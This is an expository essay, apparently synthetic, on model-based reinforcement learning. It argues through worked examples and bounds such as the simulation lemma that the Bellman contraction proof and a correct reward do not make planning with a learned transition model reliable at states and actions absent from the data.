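# Do a correct reward and a contraction proof make planning with a learned model trustworthy everywhere?

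## Bellman operators, contraction and the argument in question

Reinforcement learning improves an agent's behaviour using numerical rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, then plans with that model. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) count among the landmarks of this approach the Dreamer agents, which learn complex behaviour entirely from imagined experience, and DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules.

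The planning half of the method is much older than the learning half. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) studied a system that is described by a set of "state variables" and in which someone makes decisions at certain times. Bertsekas, in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, dates the discounted-cost version to Bellman and Shapley in the 1950s and credits Denardo (1967) with viewing its central mapping as a contraction. The contraction property gives planning an unusually strong convergence proof. It is harder to say how much that proof is worth to an agent that learned its model from data, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

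### The decision problem

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard setting, the Markov decision process, by five components. A state s describes the agent's situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. An action a is one of the options available to the agent in that state. The transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and they depend only on the current state and action. The reward r(s,a) is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent receives immediately. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, determines how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps away given weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in about seven steps, and the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) = 10.

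A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Its action value Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity for an agent that starts in s, takes action a first, and then follows π. At least one policy that never randomises is best from every state. Its values are the optimal values, V∗ and Q∗. In the classical theory, planning means computing these values.

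### The two Bellman operators

The sum that defines V^π runs over an infinite future. Bellman's device replaces it with a single step of lookahead, repeated. Take any table V that assigns a number to each state, right or wrong, and compute a new table from it:

(T^π V)(s) = Σ over a of π(a|s) { r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

This is the Bellman operator for a fixed policy. It sets each state's new value estimate to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected old estimate for the next state. Applying it to the true value V^π leaves V^π unchanged, so V^π is a fixed point of the operator.

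For optimal control the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum:

(TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

Its fixed point is V∗. The same operator has an action-value form, in which the maximum moves inside the sum:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Many learning algorithms use the second form because the agent can pick an action from Q∗ by comparing the entries for its current state, whereas picking one from V∗ also requires the transition probabilities. The fixed-policy operator is linear, so for a modest number of states one can solve for V^π directly as a system of linear equations. The maximum in T makes it nonlinear, so the usual method is value iteration, which starts from any table and repeatedly applies T to every state. Each pass is called a sweep.

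### Contraction and Banach's theorem

Whether value iteration arrives anywhere depends on how one measures the distance between two tables. The theory uses the worst-case norm, the largest gap at any single state:

‖V − W‖ = max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|

If two tables agree at 999 states and differ by 5 at the last one, the distance between them is 5, although their average difference is only 0.005. A difference counts in full under this norm however rare it is, and much of the later argument depends on this.

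A map is a contraction if it brings any two inputs closer by at least a fixed factor below 1. Both Bellman operators satisfy this with factor γ, since neither averaging over next states nor taking a maximum can widen the largest gap, and the discount then shrinks it:

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

Given this inequality, a theorem Stefan Banach stated in 1922 guarantees that the map has exactly one fixed point and that applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. The theorem requires a complete space, meaning one in which every sequence whose terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another has a limit inside the space. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, checks that bounded value functions under the worst-case norm form such a space, whether the state space is finite or continuous.

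The proof starts from the fact that each sweep moves the table at most γ times as far as the sweep before. By a geometric series, the total movement after sweep k is at most γᵏ/(1−γ) times the length of the first move. The tables therefore form a Cauchy sequence, which converges because the space is complete, and the limit is a fixed point of the map. The fixed point is also unique. If two fixed points were a distance d apart, applying the map would leave both in place but also bring them within γd of each other, so d must be zero.

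If γ = 0.9 and the optimal values lie between 0 and 10, a planner that starts from a table of zeros has an initial error of at most 10. After 50 sweeps the error is at most 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05. The error equals this bound when there is a single state that pays a reward of 1 at every step. The true value is then 10, and the successive estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, reaching about 9.95 after 50 sweeps.

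Chen and colleagues point out that the number of sweeps needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states. A problem with a million states needs no more sweeps than one with ten, though each sweep takes more computation. The number of sweeps does grow as γ approaches 1, in proportion to 1/(1−γ) up to a logarithmic factor. At γ = 0.99, where values can reach 100, reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 760 sweeps.

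With the geometric series, we can also check the planner's progress before we know the fixed point. The distance from the current table to the fixed point is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest change the next sweep makes to any state's value. If a sweep at γ = 0.9 changes no state's value by more than 0.005, the table it started from was within 0.05 of the fixed point.

### Where the model comes from

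The discussion so far assumes that P is known, which is rarely true outside board games and purpose-built simulators. Instead, the agent fits a model to recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. This usually means supervised regression, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes it, with the state and action as inputs and the next state as the target. When there are few states, the agent can estimate the probabilities by counting. If it has tried an action ten times in some state and reached a particular next state eight times, the learned probability P̂ of that transition is 0.8.

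The counting rule is undefined for an action the agent never tried, because it would divide zero by zero, so the programmer has to choose a default. A neural network returns a prediction for any input, but for an untried action it extrapolates from the actions in the data. So it matters how the data were collected. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. With a simulator, the learner may request a sample from any state and action. Online, the agent gets data only by acting, and must go to a state to learn about it. Offline, it receives a fixed log produced by other policies and cannot add to it. Coverage is how well the data represent the states and actions that a plan would visit. A learner with a simulator can choose its coverage, while an offline learner's coverage depends largely on what the log happens to contain.

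An agent can use its model in two ways, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls background planning and decision-time planning, terms from Sutton and Barto's textbook.

In background planning, an agent uses its model to generate training data. The idea goes back to the Dyna architecture, which Sutton proposed in 1990 to learn a world model online while using approximate dynamic programming to learn and plan with it. After each real step, a Dyna-style agent generates a batch of imagined transitions from states it has visited before and trains its value function or policy on both these and the real ones. In Dyna-Q, the tabular version, real and imagined updates use the same formula and differ only in where the sampled transition comes from (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a modern descendant, uses a group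 of neural networks as its model and generates short rollouts from real states. A rollout is a sequence of states that the model predicts by taking its own outputs as inputs. The Dreamer agents also use background planning.

In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model each time it chooses an action. It simulates candidate futures from its current state, scores them by predicted reward and takes the first action of the best one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as examples MuZero and PlaNet, an agent that plans from camera images. Engineers have long used a version of this called model predictive control, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats decision-time planning as an instance of it. Such a planner can adapt immediately when its goal changes because it has no trained policy to revise, but it is exposed to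 the model's errors anew at every step.

### True operator, model operator, computed update

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) motivates planning in a learned model by noting that the tools of optimal control would yield the best actions directly if the true dynamics were known. One therefore learns approximate dynamics and applies the same tools. Chen and colleagues write that model-based algorithms proceed "by treating the learned model as if it were accurate". The formulas look almost the same after this substitution, so it is easy to say "the Bellman operator" without noticing which of several things one means, three of which need separate names.

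The true Bellman operator T, defined above, uses the real transition probabilities P. Its fixed point is V∗, the highest value any policy can achieve in the real environment.

The model Bellman operator, T̂, is the same update with the learned probabilities P̂ in place of the real ones:

(T̂V)(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

Write V̂ for its fixed point, the best that any policy can achieve inside the model.

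The computed update, which is the one the software runs, rarely evaluates T̂ in full. It samples a few next states instead of summing over all of them, cuts its rollouts short, and stores values in a neural network, where changing one state's value disturbs others. In Dyna-style agents the model also changes during planning, so the update's target changes too. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, no closed-form guarantee covers convergence of the whole loop of learning and planning, even for small tables. The remaining guarantee is consistency of the learned model under the distribution of states and actions that the agent visits.

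The true operator, the model operator and the computed update can give different results even in a single update. Suppose an action earns nothing now and leads either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0. The real chance of the good outcome is 0.7, but in the agent's data it occurred eight times out of ten. With γ = 0.9, the true operator assigns the action a value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the model operator assigns it 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A computed update that samples one next state from the model produces a target of either 9 or 0, and the network then moves part of the way towards that target.

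Search at decision time is closely related to T̂. In a deterministic model, an exhaustive search over sequences of H actions, with an estimate V attached to the final state, returns the same value for the current state as H applications of T̂ to V. Practical planners try only some of the sequences, so they also perform a computed update. The term "planning operator" means any procedure that turns a model and a reward into values or actions, including both search and updates based on T̂.

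### The argument

With these pieces one can state an argument that is tempting because most of it is mathematics:

1. The reward function is correct, and the agent knows it.
2. The Bellman operator that the agent plans with is a contraction in the worst-case norm.
3. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates reach that point from any start.
4. The planner is therefore trustworthy everywhere: its values are close enough to the truth for good decisions at every state and action it may query, including those absent from its data.

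Premise 1 is part of the task specification. Chen and colleagues assume it throughout their book for convenience, though it can often be relaxed. Many practical systems instead learn a reward predictor along with the transitions. Assuming the premise removes an error with a known bound. If two problems differ only in their rewards, by at most 0.1 at any state and action, then at γ = 0.9 their optimal values differ by at most 1.

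Premise 2 concerns an algebraic property of the update, and it has to be checked separately for the true operator, the model operator and the computed update. Premise 3 is Banach's theorem applied to whichever of the three premise 2 refers to.

Step 4, the conclusion, is about how well the planner's values match the world. It depends on the distance between V̂ and V∗, on the coverage of the data, and on which parts of the model the planner reaches when it searches for high reward. The worst-case norm bounds the error at all states together, so after those 50 sweeps every state's value is within about 0.05 of its value at the fixed point, even if the agent has never visited that state. This is why the mathematics seems to justify the word "everywhere".

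## What the proof shows when the model is learned and the reward is correct

The contraction bound holds even at states the agent has never visited, because no step of its proof depends on data. For the same reason, it holds whether the model is good or bad, as the proof for the model operator T̂ shows.

### The contraction, line by line

Take any two value tables V and W and any state s, and let a be an action that attains the maximum in (T̂V)(s).

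1. (T̂V)(s) − (T̂W)(s) ≤ { r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) } − { r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) W(s′) }, because a need not be the best action for W.
2. The rewards cancel, which leaves γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) { V(s′) − W(s′) }.
3. This is at most γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) ‖V − W‖, because no probability is negative.
4. That equals γ ‖V − W‖, because the probabilities sum to 1.

Swapping V and W gives the same bound on the opposite difference. Since s was arbitrary, the bound holds at the state with the largest gap, so ‖T̂V − T̂W‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

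The proof needs a discount below 1 and, for each state and action, a row of transition numbers that forms a probability distribution. No step compares P̂ with P. The reward doesn't have to be correct either. It drops out at step 2, so a planner with an absurd reward would converge just as reliably.

A model can fail the requirement on its rows. If a row of nonnegative numbers summed to 1.2, the guaranteed factor at γ = 0.9 would be 1.08, and the proof would fail. This rarely happens in software, because the usual output layer for probabilities normalises them, and a network that predicts a single next state in effect gives that state probability 1. Even an untrained network meets the requirement. So does a table of random positive numbers, once the programmer has divided each row by its sum, and value iteration on that table has the same convergence guarantee as value iteration on the real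 probabilities.

Planning with the learned transitions P̂ converges to V̂, the optimal value in the learned model rather than in the real environment. The states, actions, rewards and discount, together with P̂, form a Markov decision process, so everything Chen and colleagues prove about planning with known transitions holds in it. Changing the algorithm makes no difference. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the best actions under that evaluation, has the same γᵏ guarantee and reaches the same V̂.

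### What a small residual certifies

The largest change that another sweep would make, ‖V − T̂V‖, is called the Bellman residual under the model. The planner's progress check, applied to T̂, reads

‖V − V̂‖ ≤ ‖V − T̂V‖ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the distance to V̂. The same check with T in place of T̂ would bound the distance to V∗, but it needs the residual under the real transition probabilities. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that the true operator isn't directly accessible without the transition probabilities or a consistent estimate of them. A residual of one in a million is therefore good evidence that the planner has solved its model, but it doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

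Recorded transitions can be used to estimate the true Bellman residual without a model. For a logged step from s to s′ under action a, the temporal-difference error is r(s,a) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), and its average over real next states equals the true residual at that state and action. But this works only for states and actions in the log, and the worst-case bound needs the largest residual over all states and actions.

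### The stay-or-jump example

The two fixed points can be far apart, as in a small problem called stay-or-jump, with γ = 0.9. In state S the agent can stay, which gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves it in S, or jump, which gives 0. A jump leads to state G with probability p and otherwise to a pit. G gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the pit gives 0 forever. The true p is 0.1. The agent knows every reward exactly, but its log contains no jumps, and the p in its model is a guess of 0.9.

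| | Real world (p = 0.1) | Model (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of G | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the pit | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in S forever | 5 | 5 |
| Jumping | 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Best action in S | stay | jump |

The agent jumps, expecting 8.1, but gets 0.9 on average. Staying would have given it 5, so jumping loses 4.1.

The computation is correct. Starting from a table of zeros, the planner begins to prefer jumping at the third sweep. After 50 sweeps it values S at 8.05, and the next sweep would change no entry by more than about 0.005. Because the learned model's operator contracts at rate 0.9, the table is within about 0.05 of V̂. Fifty sweeps of the true operator, which also contracts at rate 0.9, would have given S a value of 4.97.

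Suppose the real p had been 0.9. Jumping would then be the right choice, worth 3.1 more than staying. But the log contains no jumps, so it would be the same, and so would the model, the sweeps and the residual. No check on the planner's arithmetic can therefore distinguish the two cases. The agent's choice depends on the default that the programmer or the network supplied for the untried action. The agent jumps if that default puts p above 5/9, so a default of 0.5 would have made it stay.

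A probability error much smaller than 0.8 can also reverse a ranking. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a two-step task with correct rewards in which an arbitrarily small transition error makes the planner prefer the worse of two actions. The planner loses little by this mistake, because the true gap between the actions shrinks with the error. The same happens in stay-or-jump near its threshold. With a true p of 0.55 and a learned one of 0.56, the agent still jumps when it should stay, but loses only 0.05.

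### Wrong dynamics as a wrong reward

One might still hope that the correct reward limits the damage, since the agent at least wants the right thing. A short piece of algebra undercuts this. Define an altered reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of { P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) } V̂(s′)

The model's fixed point satisfies V̂(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) }. Adding and subtracting γ Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) inside the braces turns this into

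V̂(s) = max over a of { r̃(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) }

This is the Bellman equation for the real transition probabilities and the reward r̃. The true operator is a contraction under any bounded reward, so the equation has exactly one solution, and V̂ is the optimal real-world value for r̃. The expressions in braces are also equal for each action, so the best actions are the same. An agent with the correct reward and the wrong transition model therefore chooses exactly as it would if it knew the real transitions but had the reward r̃ instead.

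In stay-or-jump, the two rewards differ only for jumping, where the extra term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. The agent acts as if jumping itself gave a reward of 7.2, although no real reward in the task exceeds 1. The extra term is so large because it multiplies an error in probability by a difference in value, and values accumulate reward over the whole future.

The altered reward depends on V̂, unlike a formula that a careless designer might have written down, so the same faulty model produces a different distortion for each task. If G gave a reward of 0.1 per step instead of 1, the extra term for jumping would be 0.72, the model's value for jumping would be 0.81, and the agent would correctly stay.

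Any distortion is systematic. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that zero-mean noise in the reward leaves the updates of REINFORCE, a standard method for improving a policy from sampled rollouts, correct on average. A consistent bias in the reward can skew the updates, and averaging over more rollouts doesn't correct them. The 7.2 has the same sign and size every time the agent considers jumping, so imagining more jumps can't average it out.

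Other papers also connect transition errors to reward errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the true ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse it too, though some reversals caused by a wrong reward could not be caused by any wrong model. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies an observer who infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and bounds the error in that reward partly by the error in the observer's transition model. In stay-or-jump, an observer who knew the true odds and saw the agent jump would reasonably infer that its reward favoured jumping.

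*TRAM* (2024) shows that, for a fixed policy, the model's fixed point has a residual of at most δᵣ + 2γBδₚ under the true operator. Here δᵣ is the worst-case reward error, δₚ is the worst-case transition error, and B is a bound on values. If the reward is correct, δᵣ is zero, but the transition term 2γBδₚ is unchanged.

As *TRAM* points out, a correct reward rule does not guarantee a correct estimate of the immediate reward if the reward depends on where the action leads. The agent then needs its transition model to work out even the immediate reward. Suppose the designer of stay-or-jump had specified a reward of 1 for landing in G. The agent would know the correct rule, but the expected reward of a jump would be 0.1 in the real world and 0.9 in the model. Many natural rewards have this form, such as a point for a block that ends up in the box.

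### A correct formula on an incorrect state

So far, the model's only errors have been in how likely it makes real states. A model that generates images or long vectors of numbers can also produce states that never occur, and it is unclear what a correct reward for those states would be.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple video game called Shooter. A ship fires bullets at three targets, losing 1 point per shot and gaining 20 for a bullseye or 10 for any other hit. The model predicts each pixel of the next frame from a small patch of pixels around it. The patch is too small to show a bullet arriving beneath a target, so the model predicts a garbled explosion that never appears in the game. The game's reward function could assign any number to that frame and still be right about every frame that can occur. The best number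 for planning would be 20, since the garbled frame stands for a bullseye, but that depends on this model's particular flaw and can't be learned from any game data.

Talvitie therefore proposes measuring reward quality differently, by running the model and the environment side by side with the same actions and comparing, at each step, the reward the agent would really receive with the reward predicted for the model's state. For deterministic environments and action sequences chosen without looking at the state, Talvitie proves that this reward error bounds the error in the planner's values. The bound is at least as tight as one that adds the transition error to the reward error on real states. The new measure also counts no error when the model's state is wrong but the predicted reward is right. In the experiments, training the reward predictor on the model's own states could make planning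 succeed despite a flawed model, whereas planning with a supposedly perfect reward function could fail catastrophically.

The problem gets worse as the model's predictions drift. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the reward error at each imagined step by two terms: the predictor's one-step error and a term proportional to the distance between the imagined state and the real one. The second term can grow with the length of the rollout even if the first stays tiny.

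*DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models for robotics using people as judges of success. It took 240 action sequences from four robot policies, had world models generate videos of the results, and asked people to label each video as a success or a failure. It then compared the labels with what happened when a simulator executed the same actions. For the baseline model, the two success rates differed by 12.92 percentage points on average. A line fitted to its results predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails, because the model tended to show completed tasks where the grasp had failed in the simulator. Further training of the world model cut the average error to 7.08 points. The labellers could presumably recognize a completed task, so most of the baseline's error must come from the videos.

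*WoVR* (2026) describes the same failure during training. Errors build up early in long imagined rollouts until the video shows a success that didn't happen, and the policy learns to pursue that false success. *WoVR* starts some rollouts close to a task's critical moments, so that fewer errors accumulate before the outcome.

### Learned reward predictors

Most recent agents have no reward formula to apply to their predictions, so they learn the reward too. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, whose network predicts a reward at every step of an imagined future. Training moves each prediction towards the reward the agent observed after the same number of real steps. This trains the reward predictor on states the model generated, much as Talvitie recommends, but only along action sequences the agent actually took.

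Experiments show this restriction. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) used models from different stages of training to evaluate the agent's policies from every stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage and less accurate for the others, including the better policies that planning is supposed to find. In two board games and three Atari games, however, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that MuZero still performed well even as its model lost accuracy over longer simulations, because the search corrected some of the errors. MuZero also keeps playing real games as it trains, so acting on a bad plan produces data that can correct it.

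Offline agents lack that second safeguard. Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) improves its policy entirely inside a frozen world model, where a learned reward head labels the imagined steps. A frozen copy of the original policy helps keep the new one close to the behaviour in the data. Without a constraint of this kind, low average error on the data offers little protection. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the agent's data include very little of one region of the state space, so the region has almost no effect on the training loss. The model assigns a reward of 20 to a state there, although every real reward in the region is negative, and the best policy in the model goes straight to that state.

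That case is hypothetical, but arbitrary predictions are easy to reproduce where a model has no data. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained a group of reward models on the same log, which covered only one of two slot-machine arms. The models' predictions were close together for the logged arm, but their spread was about ten times as large for the other.

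For robots that learn from video, the reward is often a model that classifies video clips as successes or failures. The classifier in *WMPO* (2025) is trained on clips of real attempts and then scores imagined ones. Such classifiers can make mistakes. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model labeled too many attempts as successes when asked for a yes or no, and that counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 removed many of these false positives.

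However, a stricter classifier can't correct a false video. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often successful action sequences rank above failed ones when judged by their predicted outcomes. Their starting model ranked about 29% of these pairs wrongly. Training the world model further against recorded trajectories reduced this to about 15%. They also warn that models trained only on demonstrations, which mostly show success, can become too optimistic once a policy strays from what was demonstrated.

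The policy in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) strayed in this way. After one round of training inside the world model, it had learned to move in front of a cube instead of grasping it, because the world model represented such near misses poorly. More data on near misses led to precise grasps. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trained no reward model for one of its world models because it considered that model too inaccurate for optimising a policy.

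A learned reward can be reliable where there are data. *Rollback* (2026) replayed the actions of eight failed real-robot attempts in its world model, five times each, and the reward model classified none of the 40 imagined versions as successes. But the world model had trained on those same eight attempts, so the result leaves untried actions untested.

### Distance to a goal as the reward

Some planners replace the reward with a goal image. An encoder turns images into vectors, the model predicts the vector that a sequence of actions would produce, and the planner picks the sequence whose final vector is closest to the goal's. No one has to specify a reward, but the method relies on nearby vectors representing nearby states of the world.

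*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on LeWorldModel, a recent world model of this type, in TwoRoom, a simple task where a dot has to get from one room to another through a doorway. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the distance between vectors ordered positions almost perfectly. Farther out, it stopped tracking the length of the route, and some distant places scored so well that the planner got stuck there. Success fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away.

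When You et al. then replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, success on 100 of the hardest cases dropped from 24% to 19%. Measuring distance along a chain of neighbouring training examples instead raised it to 94% with the learned model and 100% with the simulator. With the simulator, the transitions were right but the original reward was wrong, the reverse of stay-or-jump. The starts and goals came from training episodes, so a lack of coverage can't explain the failure either.

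*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports the same flaw in another copy of LeWorldModel. Beyond about 120 units from the goal, moving farther away tended to lower the planner's cost. Singh replaced that cost with a network's estimate of the number of steps between two images, and the success rate on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%.

When Singh applied the repair to the original model, Talvitie's problem arose because the new cost was trained on real images but the planner applied it to imagined ones. Switching from real to imagined images raised the cost's error by only 3% on the copy, whose predictions were accurate, but by 74% on the less accurate original. Training the cost on imagined states as well reduced the increase to 11%, yet the planner still reached only 34% of distant goals, compared with 70% using a cruder linear cost. These results come from one environment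 and one training run per model.

Learned costs can generalise beyond their training data. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) reports a cost that closely matched the true route length in rooms where the wall and doorway were in positions not seen in training. The rules of movement were the same as in the training rooms, so this is a milder test than an untried action. Retraining on imagined states does not help with an action like the jump, because it relies on recorded actions to show what really followed, and the log contains no jump.

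## How far the model's fixed point can lie from the true one

In stay-or-jump the model overvalued jumping by 7.2 because it had the odds of one action wrong. Bounding such errors in general takes a measure of how wrong the transitions are. The usual choice is total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn the model's prediction into the true one. Its largest value over all states and actions is

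δ = max over s and a of ½ Σ over s′ of |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|

The sum is halved because it counts misplaced probability twice, once where there is too little and once where there is too much. In stay-or-jump, the model moves 0.8 of the probability from the pit to G, so δ = 0.8.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the standard bound, known as the simulation lemma, in a 2002 study of efficient exploration. It compares the value of one fixed policy π in the real world with its value in the model. The usual proof, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce from lecture notes, looks one step ahead. If the reward is correct, it cancels, and for the action a that π takes in s the gap is

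V̂^π(s) − V^π(s) = γ Σ over s′ of { P̂(s′|s,a) V̂^π(s′) − P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) }

Adding and subtracting P̂(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) splits this into the model's error at the current step and the gap that remains afterwards:

γ Σ over s′ of { P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) } V^π(s′) + γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) { V̂^π(s′) − V^π(s′) }

Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving δ of the probability changes the expected next value by at most δ/(1−γ). The remaining gap is an average of gaps at later states, so it can't exceed the largest gap at any state, D. Hence D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, which rearranges to

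D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the scale of the values, and the other comes from the model's error, which can recur at every later step. If the reward were also wrong by at most ε at any state and action, the bound would grow by ε/(1−γ).

The lemma also bounds the distance between the two fixed points. Let π̂ be the best policy in the model and π∗ the best in reality. V̂ is the value of π̂ in the model, and the real value of π̂ can't exceed V∗, so V̂ − V∗ is at most the model's error in the value of π̂. By the same reasoning, V∗ − V̂ is at most the model's error in the value of π∗.

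According to Lobel and Parr, Kearns and Singh stated their condition for each transition probability separately, and later work replaced it with a condition on the whole row of transition probabilities. The difference matters when there are many possible next states. If each of 1,000 probabilities is off by only 0.001, the model may have misplaced half of the total probability.

### Overlap and the tight bound

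When γ = 0.99 and the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the simulation lemma allows a value error of up to 99. No value can exceed 100, so this bound rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr show that much of the bound's looseness comes from the proof.

The recursion adds up to δ of misplaced probability at every step, so its bound on the total after t steps is tδ. With δ = 0.01, the bound reaches 100% after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions, which they compute by taking the smaller of each state's two probabilities at step t and summing over all states. The overlap starts at 1. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − δ of it moves to the same next states under both the real dynamics and the model, so after t steps it is at least (1−δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 37% after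 100 steps and 13% after 200.

Where the distributions overlap, both worlds pay the same reward. On the rest, the difference is at most 1 per unit of probability, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ. Summing these differences with weights γᵗ gives

D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

Replacing 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ with tδ in the same sum gives the old bound exactly. The two bounds nearly agree when δ is very small, and the old one is the tightest bound that is linear in δ.

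Lobel and Parr show that no smaller bound holds for every problem by constructing two two-state worlds that attain this one. In the real world, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives 0, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. The model is identical, except that the agent moves from the rewarding state to the other with probability δ at each step. The rewarding state is worth 1/(1−γ) in the real world and 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) in the model, as if the discount factor had fallen from γ to γ(1−δ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the two values are 100 and 50.25. Swapping the worlds gives an overoptimistic model with an error of the same size.

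| γ | Misplaced probability δ | Largest possible value | Old bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 (stay-or-jump) | 10 | 72 | 8.78 |

For stay-or-jump, the actual error of 7.2 equals the one-step term in the recursion, γδ/(1−γ). The old bound multiplies this term by ten to allow for the same mistake at every later step, but the agent jumps only once. The tight bound also allows for repeated mistakes, so it is still a little too high.

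*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) still states the older form of the bound as the standard lemma. The older form is simpler and nearly as tight when δ is small. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the tightness result to argue for changing how models are trained, since no sharper analysis of the same quantity will shrink the bound.

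### The loss from acting on the model

A value error does no harm unless it changes what the agent does. The loss that matters is V^π∗ − V^π̂, the real value the agent gives up by following the model's best policy. Lobel and Parr bound it by adding and subtracting the two policies' values in the model:

V^π∗ − V^π̂ = { V^π∗ − V̂^π∗ } + { V̂^π∗ − V̂^π̂ } + { V̂^π̂ − V^π̂ }

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. Each outer bracket compares one policy's values in the model and the true world, so it is at most D. The loss is therefore at most 2D. In stay-or-jump, the first bracket is 0 because the model is right about staying. The other two are 5 − 8.1 = −3.1 and 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2, so the loss is 4.1.

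*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) applies the same argument to a restricted set of policies. The argument holds if the set contains the comparison policy and the planner finds the policy in the set that performs best in the simulator. If the planner falls short of the model's optimum, the loss bound grows by the shortfall.

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the loss bound is 99.5 out of a possible 100. A small example comes close to this bound, so its factor of two has little slack. An agent chooses between two rooms. In reality, room A gives a reward of 0.98 per step forever, and room B gives none. In the model, an agent in room A has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that never gives any reward, while an agent in room B has a 1% chance per step of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Room A is therefore worth 49.2 in the model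 and room B 49.7. The agent picks room B and receives a total discounted reward of 0 instead of 98, although each row of its model misplaces at most 1% of the probability.

Under the tight bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 at this discount factor requires δ below about 0.00026. The model would have to place all but roughly one part in 4,000 of the probability correctly at every state and action, including those absent from the data.

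### Worst-case error and average error

Training reduces the model's average error over recorded transitions, not its worst-case error δ. Each state and action counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the log. In stay-or-jump, the model predicts every recorded transition perfectly, so its average error is zero, but its worst-case error is 0.8. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, warn that a learning algorithm can easily produce a small average error and a very large worst-case one.

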